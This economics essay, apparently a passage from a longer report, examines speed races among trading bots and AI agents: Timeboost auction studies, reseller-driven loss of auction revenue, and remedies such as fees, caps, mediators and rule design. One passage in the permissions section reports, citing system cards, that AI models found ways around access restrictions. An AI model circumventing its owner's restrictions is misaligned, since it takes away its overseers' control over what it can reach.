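Capponi and Zhu model the bots on such a network as contestants in Tullock's raffle. Each copy of a transaction takes a random time to arrive, so a bot that sends more copies is more likely to be first. An auction winner that sends *k* copies multiplies each rival's chance of being first by e^(−*k*λ*T*), where *T* is the head start and 1/λ is the average delay of one copy.

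Suppose three traders compete for $100, each copy costs $1, and the head start is a twentieth of the average delay. Solving the model's equations gives the following results:

| | Without the auction | With the auction |
|---|---|---|
| Copies sent by the winner of the auction | – | 20 |
| Copies sent by all three traders | 67 | 30 |
| Paid in the auction | $0 | $67 |
| Kept by each trader | $11 | $1 |

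The two losers send only about five copies each, because the winner's head start makes most of their attempts unlikely to succeed. Capponi and Zhu prove that, in their model, the auction always reduces the total number of copies and raises the platform's revenue when the platform receives the fees for copies. The auction payment is a transfer, so the gain to society comes from sending 37 fewer copies. The traders are worse off, so we should expect them to look for a way around the auction.

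To test the model, Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four other networks from two months before the launch to two months after it. They counted a transaction as repeated if an identical one had appeared within two seconds. Relative to the other networks, repeated transactions on Arbitrum fell by about 0.70 standard deviations (a measure of the usual variation in the data), and revenue from auctions and repeated transactions rose by 0.71 to 0.73. A separate comparison with Arbitrum's own past suggests that repeated transactions fell by 36% to 44%.

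The comparison with other networks strengthens the study, because trading on all of them rises and falls together. But the study covers only one network with the auction, and only the auction's first two months. It would also miss a bot that changed its transactions slightly each time.

Messias and Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, followed Timeboost until April 2026 and are much more critical of it. Three bidders won 99.74% of the 494,608 auctions: the trading firms Wintermute and Selini Capital, and Kairos, which resells access to the fast lane. Of the 48.5 million transactions sent through the fast lane, 30.49% failed. Messias and Torres conclude that the auction moved wasteful attempts into the fast lane instead of ending them.

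Their own figures for the whole network are more encouraging. Failed transactions fell from 13.83% of the total before the launch to 12.61% after it. Without other networks for comparison, we can't tell whether Timeboost caused that fall, but it is consistent with the larger fall in identical copies that Capponi and Zhu found. The failure rate inside the fast lane can't be compared with an earlier figure because the lane didn't exist before the launch.

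One block does suggest that the race partly moved into the fast lane. Messias and Torres examined a block in which Kairos had sent six of its customers' transactions through the fast lane. Two succeeded and four failed, but all six succeeded when the researchers replayed each one by itself. The customers appear to have been chasing the same opportunity, so several of them had paid for the fast lane and still had to compete with each other inside it.

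Having only three winners is a different problem from waste. In the raffle, fewer rivals use up less of the prize. But an auction with few serious bidders brings in little money, and small traders may object that they can never win.

### When the bidders stop competing

That loss of money soon followed. In February 2026, Wintermute and Selini almost stopped bidding against each other and bought access from Kairos instead. Mamageishvili, Schlegel and Taslimi (2026), in *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*, studied the change. (Mamageishvili works at Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum.)

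For the first six days, Kairos won 99.6% of rounds, usually at little more than the minimum price. Arbitrum then raised the minimum from 0.001 to 0.0075 ETH, and almost everyone stopped bidding. Over the next week, only 194 rounds received a bid. When Arbitrum restored the old minimum, bidding resumed, but the price paid was typically 14.8% of the highest bid, compared with 62.7% before the change.

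The two firms' trading profits stayed about the same, so the main effect was that the traders and Kairos kept more of the money. Mamageishvili and colleagues saw no explicit agreement between the firms, and couldn't see what the firms paid Kairos. There was also an innocent reason to use a reseller, because bidders had found it hard to predict what any given minute would be worth, and Kairos let them buy access when an opportunity appeared.

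For a platform, the warning sign is a growing gap between the highest bid and the price paid. Mamageishvili and colleagues suggest making winners pay their own bids, or raising the minimum price when the market is volatile. They calculate that a volatility-based minimum would have brought in at least 80% of the sum of the highest bids between August 2025 and January 2026. But that calculation uses past bids, and traders facing a higher minimum might have bid less or stayed away, as they did in February.

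If winners pay their own bids, each bidder has a reason to bid less than the right is worth, so the right may not go to the bidder who values it most. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, studied this problem for AI agents that bid to answer users' questions. In the worst case, the auction achieves about 63% of the best possible value. If at least two bidders always value the prize at no less than half the average highest value, the guarantee rises to 82%. These agents compete to do useful work, so the figures don't measure spending on races, but they give a platform another reason to want several serious bidders.

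### Publishing, pooling and charging

Publishing news to everyone at once removes the advantage of paying for an early copy. Ending the two-second early release of the University of Michigan's survey removed that advantage, and the survey continued. But firms can still race to read the news and trade on it. An exchange can reduce this racing by pausing trading for a few seconds around a scheduled announcement, then reopening with a batch auction.

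Publication fails if nobody will pay to produce the information once it is free. The signs would be smaller samples, later reports or a discontinued survey. Early news can also leave people without insurance, as it did Hirshleifer's two farmers.

Pooling suits data that many rivals would otherwise collect separately, such as the web pages in the earlier crawler example. Rivals may leave the pool if its data is too old, or secretly collect their own to get ahead. The website's owner could easily detect secret crawling, because the separate crawlers would still appear in the site's records.

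Charging for access makes an agent's owner consider the costs the agent imposes on others. The charge should depend on use, because a fee per request makes every extra attempt more expensive, while a flat fee such as Truth API's does not. The minimum fees on the Base network show some promise, since many of the heaviest-searching bots left as the fees rose. But a high fee also discourages useful searches, so a platform should check whether customers still find the cheapest seller.

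### Buyers' agents that wait and compare

Shopping agents that accept the first proposal reward sellers for answering quickly. A buyer's agent can remove that reward by waiting for a fixed time, then comparing all the proposals it has received and ignoring their order of arrival. This amounts to a small batch auction that the buyer can run without the platform's permission.

The wait should be long enough for an ordinary seller to answer. The agent has to keep each proposal secret from the other sellers. Otherwise, sellers will compete to answer last so they can undercut everyone else by a cent.

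Nobody has tested whether such agents reduce sellers' spending on speed. A platform could start by delaying randomly chosen proposals by a few seconds, but still delivering them within the waiting time. If the delayed sellers win less often, the agents are still favouring early answers.

### Rewards that don't pay for beating rivals

An agent may spend more if its instructions or training reward it for coming first. Suppose an agent's reward counts a win as worth $20 more than the $100 its owner receives. Two such agents in the raffle behave as if the prize were $120 and spend $60 between them instead of $50. Owners can avoid this extra $10 by rewarding their agents for profit after all costs, which each owner can do without anyone else's cooperation. The other $50 remains because spending a share of it is in each owner's interest.

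A firm with many agents can save more. If it sends ten agents after the same $100 and rewards each for its own profit, theory predicts that they will spend $90 between them competing for it. If it rewards them for the firm's total profit and lets them coordinate, one agent can make a single $1 query for all of them. The firm could check for the problem by counting how often its own agents buy the same data or bid for the same item.

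### Narrow permissions and spending caps

An owner can also limit which files an agent may open, which services it may buy from and how much it may spend. The causal test from Everitt and colleagues helps the owner choose these limits by identifying which records an agent has a reason to look at. Firms already restrict access for security, but the system cards of OpenAI and Anthropic describe models that found ways around such restrictions. An owner should therefore enforce limits outside the model, for example by never giving the agent the password, and log refused requests.

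Spending caps work best when they apply to everyone, as the two-agent raffle for $100 shows:

| Who has a $5 cap | Total spending | First agent's profit | Second agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| Only the first agent | $22 | $17 | $60 |
| Both agents | $10 | $45 | $45 |

Both owners would gain from a shared cap, but neither would want to be capped alone. A platform could impose the cap if it can tell which agents belong to the same owner. If it can't, an owner who wants to spend $25 will split the spending among five agents. A sudden rise in new accounts would be a warning that owners are doing this.

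Caps are a poor choice where the information is useful. A cap on weather data would also stop a grower's agent from buying the forecast the grower needs to save the fruit.

### Mediators

A mediator is a program that rivals can choose to let act for them. It publishes its rule in advance, and the rule can depend on who has joined. For the two agents in the opening example, the rule might be:

- If both agents join, buy no speed and toss a coin to decide which one trades.
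- If only one joins, spend $40 on speed for that agent.

If both agents join, each makes $50 on average. If only one joins, the mediator races on its behalf, and the one that stays out makes $10 if it spends $40 and nothing if it spends nothing. Joining is therefore better if the other agent joins, and no worse if it doesn't.

Software agents suit this arrangement well because an owner can authorise a program to act and let others inspect its code. But the example works only if the mediator knows every serious contestant. A third agent from outside could spend $40 and beat the winner of the coin toss. If the arrangement were failing, outsiders would win a growing share of the trades.

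The mediator also doesn't help the traders who sell at the old price. They still lose $100, and the agents now keep all of it. A regulator who cares about those traders should prefer a remedy that reduces the prize.

### Agreements among competitors

Rivals could instead agree to spend less, but that may be illegal. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and many other countries have similar rules.

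Suppose three firms' agents want the same box of returned phones, and an inspection report costs $5. Sharing one report saves them $10 of duplicated research, and the seller can still expect competing bids. If they also agree that only one of them will bid, they take money from the seller. That is bid-rigging, which American courts treat as illegal whatever the bidders' reasons. One mediator could arrange both the shared report and the bidding agreement, and an outsider might see only that the three agents use the same service.

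The same question arises in a milder form with Kairos. Mamageishvili and colleagues note that a shared reseller can act as a hub through which rivals compete less aggressively, even if nobody intends it.

It is safer for a regulator, or a platform acting independently of the contestants, to set a public rule that applies to everyone. The rule should cover only the wasteful activity, such as response times or repeated requests, and not prices. Firms that want to write such a rule together need legal advice first, and they should not discuss each other's bids, customers or future prices.

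### What to measure before and after

A platform should start measuring several months before it changes a rule. Most of the figures come from the logs and owners' bills described earlier.

| Measure before and after | Result that suggests failure |
|---|---|
| Value of the prize per opportunity | It hasn't changed, so rivals have the same reason to race |
| Resources spent on speed, data, models, computing and staff | One falls and another rises |
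| Failed attempts and searches, in total and per success | There are fewer agents but as many failures |
| Fees and auction payments, and who receives them | The platform earns more but resource use hasn't fallen |
| Prices, spreads and completed purchases | Customers pay more or buy less |
| How soon prices reflect news, and whether anyone uses them to make decisions | Useful decisions come later or get worse |
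| Share of wins by the largest owners, and the gap between the highest bid and the price paid | Serious bidders have left or stopped competing |
| Activity on rival platforms | The race has moved there |

The measure of resources needs the most care. Suppose the two trading agents in the opening example cut their combined spending on speed from $80 to $10 after an exchange introduces batch auctions. If they also start spending $60 on private forecasts, society has saved $10 instead of $70. The forecasts might be worthwhile if they help somebody make a better decision, so the platform has to judge their social value separately.

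A comparison group helps separate the remedy's effect from the effects of other changes. A ticket platform could apply a new rule to a random half of its concerts. But agents might move to the concerts without the rule, which would make it look more effective than it is. The platform should therefore check total spending across all concerts as well as the difference between the halves.

It should also change one rule at a time, which Taiwan's exchange did not do, and keep measuring after the first good results. Capponi and Zhu's data on Timeboost end after two months, but Timeboost's largest bidders took ten months to move to a reseller.
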